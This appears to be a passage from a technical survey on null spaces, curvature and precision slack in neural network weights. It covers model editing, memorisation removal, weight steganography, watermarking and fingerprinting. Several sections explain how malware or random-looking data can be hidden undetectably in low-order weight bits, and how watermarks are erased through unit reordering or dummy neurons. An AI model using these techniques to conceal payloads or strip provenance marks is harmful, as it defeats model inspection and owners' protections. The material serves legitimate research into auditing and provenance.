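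Bushnaq and colleagues expect real units to switch together only approximately, and they don't consider the three sources a complete list. They also propose the interaction basis, a way of rewriting a network's activations that leaves out some of this redundancy.

### Editing facts in the null space

Model editing changes particular facts in a language model without retraining it. Many methods treat W_down as a lookup table. The input activations are a key that represents a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the output is a value that represents the answer. Changing W to W′ in the worked example is such an edit, because it gives the key (1, 0, 0) a new value and leaves the values of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) unchanged.

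*AlphaEdit* does the same in real models:

1. It collects the keys K0 of 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia.
2. It computes the eigenvalues of K0·K0ᵀ, which measure how strongly the keys use each direction. Since eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, it treats those below 0.01 as zero. The matrix P projects onto the directions that remain.
3. It finds the change Δ that minimises ‖(W + Δ·P)·K1 − V1‖² + ‖Δ·P‖² + ‖Δ·P·Kp‖².

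K1 and V1 are the keys and values of the new facts, and Kp holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits.

*AlphaEdit* tested this on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. After the edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 94.2% when the question was reworded. MEMIT, an earlier method without the projection, scored 65.7% and 64.7%. With AlphaEdit, the model's scores on six tests of general ability held steady for up to 3,000 edits.

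The edits did affect closely related facts. On prompts about similar subjects, the model preferred the correct answer 67.9% of the time, down from 89.5% before the edits. The guarantee covers only the keys in the sample, which may not include the keys for these prompts.

### How much the projection protects

The projection may contribute little to these results. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the matrix P that AlphaEdit uses by default on Llama 3 8B is almost identical to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. P removed only a few dozen directions out of thousands. Switching off the projection, while keeping the penalty on large changes, gave nearly the same results over most of the range of penalties they tried. Changing the strength of the penalty made a large difference.

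*AlphaEdit* reported that adding the projection to three earlier methods improved their editing scores by 28% on average. The comparison by Yang and colleagues isolates the projection's effect more directly, because nothing else differs between the two versions. Their comparison suggests that AlphaEdit's success is weak evidence about how much can be stored in a null space. With such a loose threshold, thousands of directions count as null even though the protected keys have small components along each of them.

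When Yang and colleagues used a stricter threshold, so that P removed more directions, unrelated facts changed less but far fewer edits succeeded. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the projection weakens an edit when the new key lies largely in the protected directions. In the worked example, the change from W to W′ moves the output for the key (1, 0, 0) by (5, −2), but moves it by only (0.5, −0.2) for the key (1, 0, 0.9), which is much closer to the protected keys. Moving the second output by (5, −2) would take a weight change ten times as large.

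*FisherEdit* instead penalises changes to each weight according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. After 1,000 edits, Llama 3 8B still correctly answered 75.7% of the prompts about similar subjects, compared with 73.3% with AlphaEdit. Almost every edit succeeded with either method.

Small effects on protected facts can build up over a long series of edits and eventually stop the editing from working. *BetaEdit* made CounterFact edits one at a time and measured how often the new answer became the model's most likely one. Its method adds a penalty for disturbing the protected keys and recalculates the null space every 1,000 edits to account for the facts already edited.

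| Edits | Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit | GPT-J, AlphaEdit | GPT-J, BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97.3% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 73.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) identifies another source of error besides the threshold, because the null space is computed from a finite sample of keys. Editing several layers could also increase the error. AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. Any disturbance in layer 4 alters the activations that enter layer 5, but the projection for layer 5 is computed from the original model.

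An independent replication, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), found similar limits. It confirmed the original editing scores after 2,000 edits, but by 5,000 edits all four models tested preferred the new answer only about half the time. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

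Some of these results are hard to interpret. GPT-J's success rate fell to 48.3% at 5,000 edits and then rose to 97.8% at 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the recovery was real. Edited models wrote incoherent text even when their editing scores matched the original scores. Either the edits or a fault in the published code may have caused this.

The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. For Gemma 2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect the normalisation step after each MLP, because AlphaEdit assumes that its changes add directly to the residual stream. This could explain why edits failed, but normalisation would not by itself break the protection. If a change leaves the output of W_down unchanged for a protected key, the normalised output is also unchanged.

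### A direction that looks null and still acts

A direction that the next matrix maps almost to zero may seem to have no effect, but it can still affect the output by another route. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found this in the last layer of several language models.

After the last layer, a model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular values of its unembedding matrix, which measure how strongly each direction affects the scores. The values dropped to nearly zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the scores.

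Some hidden units in the last layer write almost entirely into those directions. Their output weights are unusually large, and weight decay should have shrunk them if they were useless. Stolfo and colleagues call these units entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's predictions, which is how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens.

For example, suppose the final vector is (2, 1, 0), and the unembedding matrix uses the first two entries as the scores of tokens A and B and ignores the third. After RMSNorm, the scores are 1.55 and 0.77, which gives A a probability of 68%. If a unit adds 5 to the third entry, the vector becomes (2, 1, 5). Its root mean square is larger, so the scores shrink to 0.63 and 0.32. A is still the more likely token, but its probability falls to 58%.

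To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the activation of one unit at a time at its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation scale held fixed. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen units. For six entropy neurons, the loss changed substantially less, and in some cases most of the change disappeared.

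Entropy neurons can have a large effect on confidence. When GPT-2 Small sees a passage for the second time, it predicts the next token with great confidence. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation during the repeat lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The neuron normally makes the model less confident, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

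Multiplying these units' output weights by the unembedding matrix would wrongly suggest that they do almost nothing. The behavioural loss detects them if it compares the model's scores or probabilities, because it includes the normalisation. A test that compares only the most likely token would miss most of their effect.

### When inputs leave the reference data

For a new input, a null-space change shifts the layer's result by ΔW·a, which depends only on the part of a that lies outside the span of the reference activations. In the worked example, the shift is (5, −2) multiplied by (a1 + a2 − a3), so it is zero when the third activation equals the sum of the other two and otherwise grows in proportion to the difference.

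The size of the weights therefore matters as well as their direction. If the added weights were a thousand times larger, a departure of only 0.001 would shift the result by (5, −2), so rounding errors or slightly unusual inputs could set off the effect. Smaller weights are less likely to change the result noticeably by accident, but they need an input further from the reference data to produce the same shift.

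A change that has no effect on one dataset may have a large effect on another, so any claim that a change has no effect must name the dataset. For instance, AlphaEdit computed its projection from Wikipedia facts, and that sample alone could not show whether the edited models would still refuse unsafe requests.

If a change ΔW to a weight matrix has even one nonzero entry, some activation vector a makes ΔW·a nonzero. The change can still leave the network's outputs the same if no input produces such a vector, as with some hidden symmetries of ReLU networks, or if later layers cancel its effect. Proving this for a large language model would mean ruling out an effect on an enormous number of possible texts, whereas a null space computed from data covers only the texts in the sample.

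## How flat are trained networks, and how much data fits in the slack?

Exact null spaces are rare in large models, so a more useful measure is how far the weights can move before the outputs change by more than a chosen limit.

The answer depends on curvature. If the behavioural loss has curvature κ along some direction, moving the weights a distance s in that direction raises the loss by about ½·κ·s². If we tolerate an increase of ε, the weights can move as far as

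s = √(2ε/κ)

With ε = 0.01, this distance is 0.014 where the curvature is 100, and 14 where the curvature is 0.0001.

Most directions are flat. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) note in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that earlier studies of the Hessian typically found a few directions with high curvature and many more with curvature near zero. In the last layer of their own small image classifier, the top 5% or so of directions held nearly all the information that the layer needed for its predictions.

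### Counting parameters at a noise scale

Where the curvature is zero, the loss may still rise with the fourth power of the distance, which the local learning coefficient takes into account. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained weights whose loss is below ε. The coefficient measures how quickly this volume grows with ε:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

If V is proportional to ε^k, then λ = k. Along a direction where the loss is quadratic, the permitted width is proportional to ε^(1/2), which adds 1/2 to λ. A direction with no effect has the same width for every ε and adds nothing. So if a network has N weights, and its loss is quadratic in every direction except N_free that have no effect, then λ = (N − N_free)/2.

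Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as twice this coefficient. In the simple case, this count equals the number of directions that matter. The standard theory takes the limit as ε approaches zero, so a direction counts as free only if it has no effect at all. Bushnaq and colleagues keep ε finite, at the noise scale, so that directions with a negligible effect also count as free.

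An example with one weight shows why the noise scale matters. Suppose the loss is L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Both terms equal c⁴ at w = c.

- If ε is well above c⁴, the fourth power dominates. The weight can range over ±ε^(1/4), so V ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and the learning coefficient is 1/4.
- If ε is well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates. The weight can range over ±ε^(1/2)/c, so V ≈ 2ε^(1/2)/c and the coefficient is 1/2.

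Solving w⁴ + c²w² = ε for w² gives the exact values in between. For c = 0.1, c⁴ is 0.0001:

| Tolerated loss ε | Largest w | Learning coefficient | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The same weight counts as half a parameter at a coarse scale and as a whole one at a fine scale. Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced this example, give the same two coefficients but make two slips. They give the threshold as c^(1/4) instead of c⁴, and their volume for small ε has c² instead of c. With c = 0.1, their threshold would be 0.56, but the coefficient is still 0.25 below that, at ε = 0.1.

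They consider the choice of noise scale an open problem. One option they suggest is the amount by which networks trained from different random starting points differ. Someone checking a model for hidden content may need a much smaller scale, since a deliberate change can be smaller than the variation between training runs.

### What low-curvature directions contain

The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too large to compute, so researchers estimate it one matrix at a time. A small change V to a matrix moves the output by bᵀ·V·a, as in the previous section. If V is the product u·vᵀ of a column and a row, this equals (b·u)·(v·a). The usual approximation, K-FAC, treats the two factors as independent. The curvature along V is then the product of two averages, one for how strongly the output responds to u and one for how large the activations are along v.

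Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to remove low-curvature components from OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens, recording the activations that entered each MLP matrix and the gradients on its output side.
2. They computed the eigenvectors of both sets. Each pair u·vᵀ is one component of the matrix, and the product of its two eigenvalues estimates its curvature.
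3. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

For example, if the gradient eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the activation eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first makes up 72% of the total, so the method keeps only that component.

They edited W_gate and W_up in three of the model's later layers. To measure memorisation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could complete famous quotations. They compared their edit with two other methods. One drops the smallest singular values of a matrix, which requires no data, and the other uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off.

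| Version of the model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Learned switching-off | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The rise from 19.0 to 22.8 means the average loss increased by 0.18, so the removed components were not completely flat.

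Removing small singular values worked about as well, so these figures alone don't show that curvature is better for choosing what to remove. The difference was clearer in an image transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Both methods cut the share of wrong labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after low-curvature directions were removed, compared with 58.9% after small singular values were removed.

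The language model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with the source text. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts dropped most. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on some of the most common kinds of fact hardly changed.

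Low-curvature directions therefore hold a good deal of content, much of it used by few inputs. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to averaging curvature over data. The loss on a single memorised passage rises steeply if certain weights change, but those weights differ from passage to passage. Averaging over millions of passages makes each of these directions look flat, while directions that many inputs share keep a high average curvature.

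Bernstein and colleagues tested this explanation on small networks, where they could compute each layer's curvature without the K-FAC approximation. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so that the network had to memorise them. Keeping only the top 45 directions in the first layer preserved nearly all of the accuracy on real images, but the network recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff could remove the memorised noise while preserving accuracy on real images.

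The result also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, 10% of the real images were deliberately given wrong labels. For one of the later layers, curvature measured on the correctly labelled images separated the memorised labels from the general skill. The separation weakened when the sample included the mislabelled images.

### Adding abilities where the loss is flat

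In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead put new abilities into low-curvature directions. They estimated the original model's curvature from 256 general texts, then trained the model on mathematics problems, restricting every weight change to directions those texts barely used. GSM8K is a test of school-level word problems, and the general-knowledge score is the average of three tests.

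| Model | Training | GSM8K | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | All directions | 36.9% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Low curvature only | 36.9% | 22.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | All directions | 59.3% | 31.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Low curvature only | 58.4% | 41.8% |

Both models started at zero, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. For Llama-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning with general text mixed in did slightly better on both measures. Even so, the Gemma result shows that flat directions can hold a substantial skill with a loss of 1.3 points in general knowledge.

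Even with the restriction, other behaviour still changes. Curvature predicts these changes reliably only for small steps. In an unlearning experiment, Xiao and colleagues found that outputs on protected data changed more than the curvature predicted, although the predicted and actual changes were correlated.

### Rare effects disappear in an average

Suppose a weight change raises the loss by 5 nats on one input in a million and has no effect on the rest. A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms. On the affected input, the model gives the right answer about 148 times less probability than before (e⁵ ≈ 148), but the average loss rises by only

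5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats

Removing low-curvature components from OLMo-2 7B raised the average loss about 36,000 times as much. Curvature is also averaged over inputs, so a direction with a curvature of 1,000 on one input in a million and zero on all others has an average curvature of 0.001.

Looking at the largest change instead of the average helps only if the sample includes the affected input. A random sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of including it, a sample of one million has a 63% chance, and a sample of three million has a 95% chance.

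Large but concentrated errors also occur in ordinary training. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small language models on invented biographies, with most weights restricted to three values. At 25 million parameters, these models had 1.58 times the perplexity of 16-bit ones, but their measured store of facts was 9% as large. Much of that store disappeared suddenly late in training, when the average loss rose by only 0.14 to 0.19 nats.

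Paudel and Sheshappanavar scored the models token by token and traced the whole increase to the month of birth, which the models could only ever guess. The measure of stored facts adds up the loss over all of a person's details, so a large enough error on the month cancels out facts that the model still knows. The 9% figure therefore exaggerates how much the models forgot. Neither the average loss nor the capacity score showed that one item was responsible, so a single total can be misleading.

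### Slack in the low-order bits

Numerical precision gives a more direct measure of slack. A 32-bit weight has one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set the power of two, and 23 mantissa bits, which hold the finer digits. Replacing the lowest 16 bits changes the weight by less than 1 part in 128. The 16-bit format bf16, common in language models, has the same sign and exponent bits but only seven mantissa bits.

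Early measurements came from small classifiers and image networks. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier demonstration, EvilModel, which stored 36.9 megabytes of malware in the 178-megabyte image network AlexNet by replacing whole weights that had little effect on the output. This lowered accuracy by about 1%. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead overwrote the low-order bits of every weight in three classifiers. Accuracy held steady until the number of overwritten bits reached a clear threshold, then fell quickly.

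Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, ran the same test on ten kinds of model and could overwrite more than half of each weight's bits before accuracy fell. The total capacity ranged from 7.04 kilobytes in a simple regression model to 44.74 megabytes in the image network InceptionV3. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier range of 19 to 27 overwritable bits per 32-bit weight.

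Much of this room came from the 32-bit format. Converting a network to bf16 removes the lowest 16 bits of every weight, which would leave 3 to 11 of the 19 to 27 spare bits. Sorting inputs into a few classes may also need less precision than writing text.

Rounding experiments give an idea of how much slack remains in language models. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) rounded the weights of three Pythia models, whose memorised training passages are public. The table shows the share of those passages that each model could still reproduce exactly, and its capability, defined as the original perplexity divided by the perplexity after rounding.

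| Model | Bits per weight | Passages kept | Capability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 8 | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| 160 million | 4 | 38.9% | 70.8% |
| 410 million | 8 | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| 410 million | 4 | 27.3% | 57.9% |
| 1 billion | 8 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 1 billion | 4 | 71.8% | 95.9% |

Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect, while rounding to 4 bits harmed recall of memorised passages more than general ability. Sasi concludes that larger models keep more of what they memorised, but the evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from only three model sizes, and the middle model kept less than the smallest.

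If a model works with 8 bits per weight, a rough calculation suggests that about two bits of each 16-bit weight are free, rather than eight, because the two formats space their values differently. In a row of about 2,000 normally distributed weights, rounding to 8 bits typically moves each weight by a little under 1% of the row's standard deviation. Replacing the lowest two mantissa bits of bf16 weights with random ones moves them by about the same amount. Two bits in each of the 6.48 billion weights in the layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA come to 1.6 gigabytes, about 3,000 times what the order of its hidden units can record.

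Random-looking data would not stand out in the mantissa bits of a bf16 model. Entropy measures how many bits of information a pattern carries on average, and *NeuralZip* (2026) measured an entropy of about 6.97 bits for the seven mantissa bits. Nearly all mantissa values are therefore about equally common, as they would be in an encrypted message. This entropy depends only on how often each pattern occurs, so it can't rule out subtler regularities.

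Exponents are far more predictable, with an entropy of 2.7 to 3.3 bits out of eight in the same measurements. *ZipServ* (2026) found that seven exponent values cover 96.4% of the weights in Llama 3 8B. Random data written over the exponents would be obvious and would change the weights enormously.

Lossless compression exploits this regularity. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) introduced a format that shrinks language models to about 70% of their usual size without changing their outputs. ZipServ estimates that a bf16 weight contains about 10.6 bits of information, and *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) estimates 11 to 12. The latter also found that 4-bit weights remain compressible, because a few values occur much more often than the others. A compressor can store common values in fewer bits, but the model still needs those values, so this redundancy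 differs from slack.

### How many bits per parameter models use

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information training can put into the weights. They trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information.

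The number of bits a model has memorised is the information in all the strings minus the bits needed to write them down with the model's help. As the dataset grew, this number levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Averaged over 16 model shapes, it was 3.51 bits in bf16 and 3.83 bits in 32-bit precision, so 16 extra bits per weight stored only 0.32 more bits of training data. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best weights.

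Estimates for facts are lower than for random strings. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that found a model stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimates for facts and random strings into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

The table below applies these figures to the layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The last two rows assume that results from much smaller models also hold for this model.

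| Measure | Bits per weight | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in bf16 | 16 | 13.0 GB |
| Information after lossless compression | about 10.6 | 8.6 GB |
| Rounding with almost no effect | 8 | 6.5 GB |
| Memorised random strings | about 3.6 | 2.9 GB |
| Memorised facts | about 2 | 1.6 GB |

Only part of the gap between 16 and 3.6 bits per weight is free space. Sasi's largest model lost 28% of its memorised passages at 4 bits per weight, even though 4 is more than 3.6. This is probably because each memory depends on sums over many weights, and those sums become inaccurate when the individual weights are rounded too coarsely. A model can need more bits of precision per weight than the bits of training data it stores per weight.

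Small additions to a model can store information about as densely as the model's own weights. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2.00 bits per parameter in LoRA updates to Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that rate, the 131,072 numbers in a rank-16 update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix could hold about 33 kilobytes.

The right prompt can make a model output data it has memorised, but not data stored in the spare low-order bits of its weights, because those bits act only as rounding noise in the network's computation.

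## Can a watermark live in weights that do not affect outputs?

The low-order bits of a model's weights have more than enough room for a watermark, but rounding the weights or training them further would overwrite it. Watermark designers therefore spread each bit of the owner's message over many weights, so that small changes to individual weights do not flip that bit.

### Reading bits through a secret projection

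Yusuke Uchida and colleagues introduced the classic scheme in 2017, and *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The owner picks one layer of an image network, averages its weights into a single list w, and creates a secret matrix X with one row for each bit of the message. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes each entry of X·w to be positive where the message has a 1 and negative where it has a 0. To read the mark from a suspect model, the owner computes X·w from that model's weights and reads the bits from the signs.

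Suppose w = (3, −1, 2, −2), with one number for each of four units. If someone reverses the order of the units, w becomes (−2, 2, −1, 3).

| Secret row | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 4, read as 1 | −2, read as 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1, 1) | −4, read as 0 | 6, read as 1 |
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | −2, read as 0 | 4, read as 1 |

All three bits flip, but the network still computes the same function if the neighbouring weights change to match. Rescaling also damages the watermark. For example, multiplying the fourth number by 10 changes the first sum from 4 to −14.

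*Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2021) tested four schemes, including Uchida's, on two standard image networks. Shuffling the units of the marked layers reduced the rate of successful verification to 0.0% for all four.

Yan and colleagues added units that leave the function unchanged, which they call dummy neurons. The simplest kind resembles the toy unit with output weight 0. Less obvious kinds are groups of units whose outputs cancel, and pairs of units that together replace one original unit. The layer then no longer has the size or order that the reading procedure requires. This attack, which they call neural structural obfuscation, reduced verification to chance level for all nine published schemes they tested, without lowering accuracy. It required no training data and no knowledge of the watermark. They also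 developed a way to remove the dummy units, but it recovered the watermark only when the owner still had the original watermarked model.

### Restoring the order of the units

One defence is to restore the units' original order before reading the watermark. Li and colleagues do this with 160 artificial images, each constructed to drive every unit in the layer to an activation near either 0 or 2.5. A unit's 160 activations serve as its code, and the owner sorts the units of a suspect model by matching their codes to a stored list. In one layer of 128 units, the constructed images identified 97.2% of the units correctly, compared with 1.0% for ordinary training images.

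With the order restored, verification in the smaller network succeeded in 95.1% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the scheme. The range fell to 75.2% to 90.3% when Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the network, and to 74.3% to 83.9% when they deleted some of its units. They calculate that the codes tolerate errors in up to 40% of their digits, but their formula gives only an upper limit. Under a stricter bound from coding theory, no set of 64 codes of this length can guarantee correct decoding when more than 39 digits, or about 24%, are wrong.

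De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, compared several ways to restore the order:

- Ranking units by the size of their weights is fragile, because some sizes differ by only about 0.00001. Rounding the weights scrambled the ranking before it reduced accuracy.
- A single input designed to spread out the units' responses worked at first, but after 1% of additional training it placed only 10% of the units correctly.
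- A separate input for each unit was reliable, but storing all these inputs took more space than the model itself.

Their own method compares weights directly. It matches each unit in the suspect model to the original unit whose weights have the highest cosine similarity to its own. Two units can respond identically to the data and still have very different weights; in one such pair, the cosine similarity was −0.02. After fine-tuning that lasted 2% as long as the original training, the method restored every unit in the tested layer to its original position.

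This method requires the original weights, and an owner who can match a suspect model's units one by one to those of the original already has good evidence of copying. A watermark is still useful if it identifies which recipient leaked the model.

### Writing the mark in the choice among equivalent weights

Fernandez and colleagues designed a scheme for tracing leaks in which each recipient gets a differently reordered or rescaled copy of the model. For each layer and each kind of symmetry, the owner lists 256 possible changes and picks one, which records one byte. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, reordering the attention heads and hidden units of 32 layers records 64 bytes, and combining all the symmetries they used records 160.

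To read a byte, the owner applies each of the 256 possible changes to the original weights and finds the result closest to the suspect's weights. Random orderings differ so much that ordinary damage rarely causes a mistake. For reorderings, the owner recovered every byte after fine-tuning, setting half the weights to zero, or rounding to 3 bits, and 99.6% of the bytes after heavy noise. A faster version that reads only 100 rows of each matrix recovered 51.4% after noise, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that an unrelated model would match a 64-byte mark this well with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰.

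The scheme achieves this robustness by using only 32 of the roughly 528,000 bytes that the order of the hidden units could record in principle.

A recipient can erase the mark by applying a fresh symmetry. If the recipient shuffles the units into a uniformly random order, the new order does not depend on the old one, so it contains no information about the mark. No method can then recover the mark, even with the original weights. Combining several kinds of symmetry helps only if the recipient overlooks one of them. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the recipient loses nothing by erasing the mark this way. The owner could still show that the model is an unauthorised copy, but not who leaked it.

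### Tying the mark to invariants

A watermark would survive a new symmetry transformation of the weights if it were written in a quantity that the transformation leaves unchanged. In *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compute a matrix A from the product of the query and key matrices, which does not depend on the choice of basis inside a head. They choose 50 tokens at random, rearrange each token's embedding vector with secret permutations, and adjust a few of the vector's entries so that multiplying A by the rearranged vectors gives almost zero.

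In their introduction, Guo and colleagues attribute the mark's stability to the condition number of the invariant, which measures how strongly small errors in a set of linear equations can affect the solution. In the method, they use this number only to help choose a version of A for which the equations have a stable solution.

To read the mark, the owner restores the order of the embedding coordinates by comparing them with the original model's. The owner then checks whether the secret permutations bring the product closer to zero than random ones do. A token matches if the secret permutations rank in the best 20%, and the owner needs 30 matches out of 50 tokens. After fine-tuning, about 80% of the tokens matched in the better models, which gives a detection rate above 99.9%. Another user's key should match a token only 20% of the time. With 100,000 users, the calculated chance that any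 wrong user reaches 30 matches is 0.007%. For Gemma-2B, where about 70% of the tokens matched, Guo and colleagues lowered the requirement to 28 matches, which gave a detection rate of 98.8% and a 0.2% chance of naming a wrong user. These figures assume that tokens match independently.

The mark changes the function slightly, because it alters the vectors of 50 tokens. The average score of Llama 3 8B on ten benchmarks was 65.56 before marking and 65.58 after. Reading the mark still depends on alignment. The published procedure pairs coordinates one to one, so reading the mark after a general rotation of the residual stream would require a different alignment method.

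In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for quantities that further training does not change. They study convolutional networks, in which small grids of weights called filters slide over an image. For example, a filter might have just two weights, 5 and 2. If the input is 1 everywhere, both weights are always multiplied by 1, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Adding 0.4 to each gives 5.4 and 2.4, and their difference is still 3.

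This difference is a simple example of a frequency component, which measures how strongly the weights vary at a particular rate across the filter. Tang and colleagues prove that certain frequency components stay fixed during training if the input is constant across the image, and argue that they stay nearly fixed if the input varies slowly across it. Reordering the filters only reorders these components, and rescaling a filter only rescales them.

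The components are stable because they lie in the null space of constant inputs. On an input of 1 everywhere, the filter outputs 5 + 2 = 7, and weights of 6 and 1 would give the same result. Constant inputs therefore produce no gradient that changes the difference between the two weights, but anyone can change that difference without affecting the output on those inputs. Tang and colleagues add another term to the training loss to make the network's accuracy fall if someone overwrites the mark.

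Anyone who knows the method can erase a watermark stored only in symmetries without changing the model's outputs. Removing one stored in an invariant means changing something the function may depend on. But some invariants have little or no effect on the function, so a watermark stored in one of those may also be removable with little or no change to the outputs.

### Fingerprints left by the random starting weights

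A fingerprint needs no preparation, because it uses patterns already present in the weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprints from deliberate watermarks, while *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls both fingerprints.

Symmetries can provide a fingerprint as well as a watermark. The loss does not change along a continuous symmetry, so its gradient in that direction is zero and does not push the weights that way. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, conclude that a model keeps the symmetry coordinates of its random starting weights. The argument is exact only under idealised conditions, which AdamW, a common training algorithm, does not fully meet. They could still recognise models after trillions of tokens of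 further training.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the order of the hidden units into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. The test has three steps:

1. In each layer, pair the units of one model with those of the other so that their rows of W_up are as similar as possible.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units, and convert it to a p-value. This is the probability of a correlation at least as high if the models started independently.
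3. Combine the p-values of all the layers into one.

If one model descends from the other, most units pair with the unit in the same position in the other model. If the models started independently, every pairing is equally likely, as long as training treats all units alike. The p-values are then exact, so a threshold of 0.01 wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs of models.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the number format. Four models unrelated to Llama 2 had p-values between 0.16 and 0.60. The test still detected that Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama also descends from Llama 2, but its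 outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

The test also linked Llama 2 70B to Miqu, a model that an anonymous user uploaded in January 2024. According to the survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked the model.

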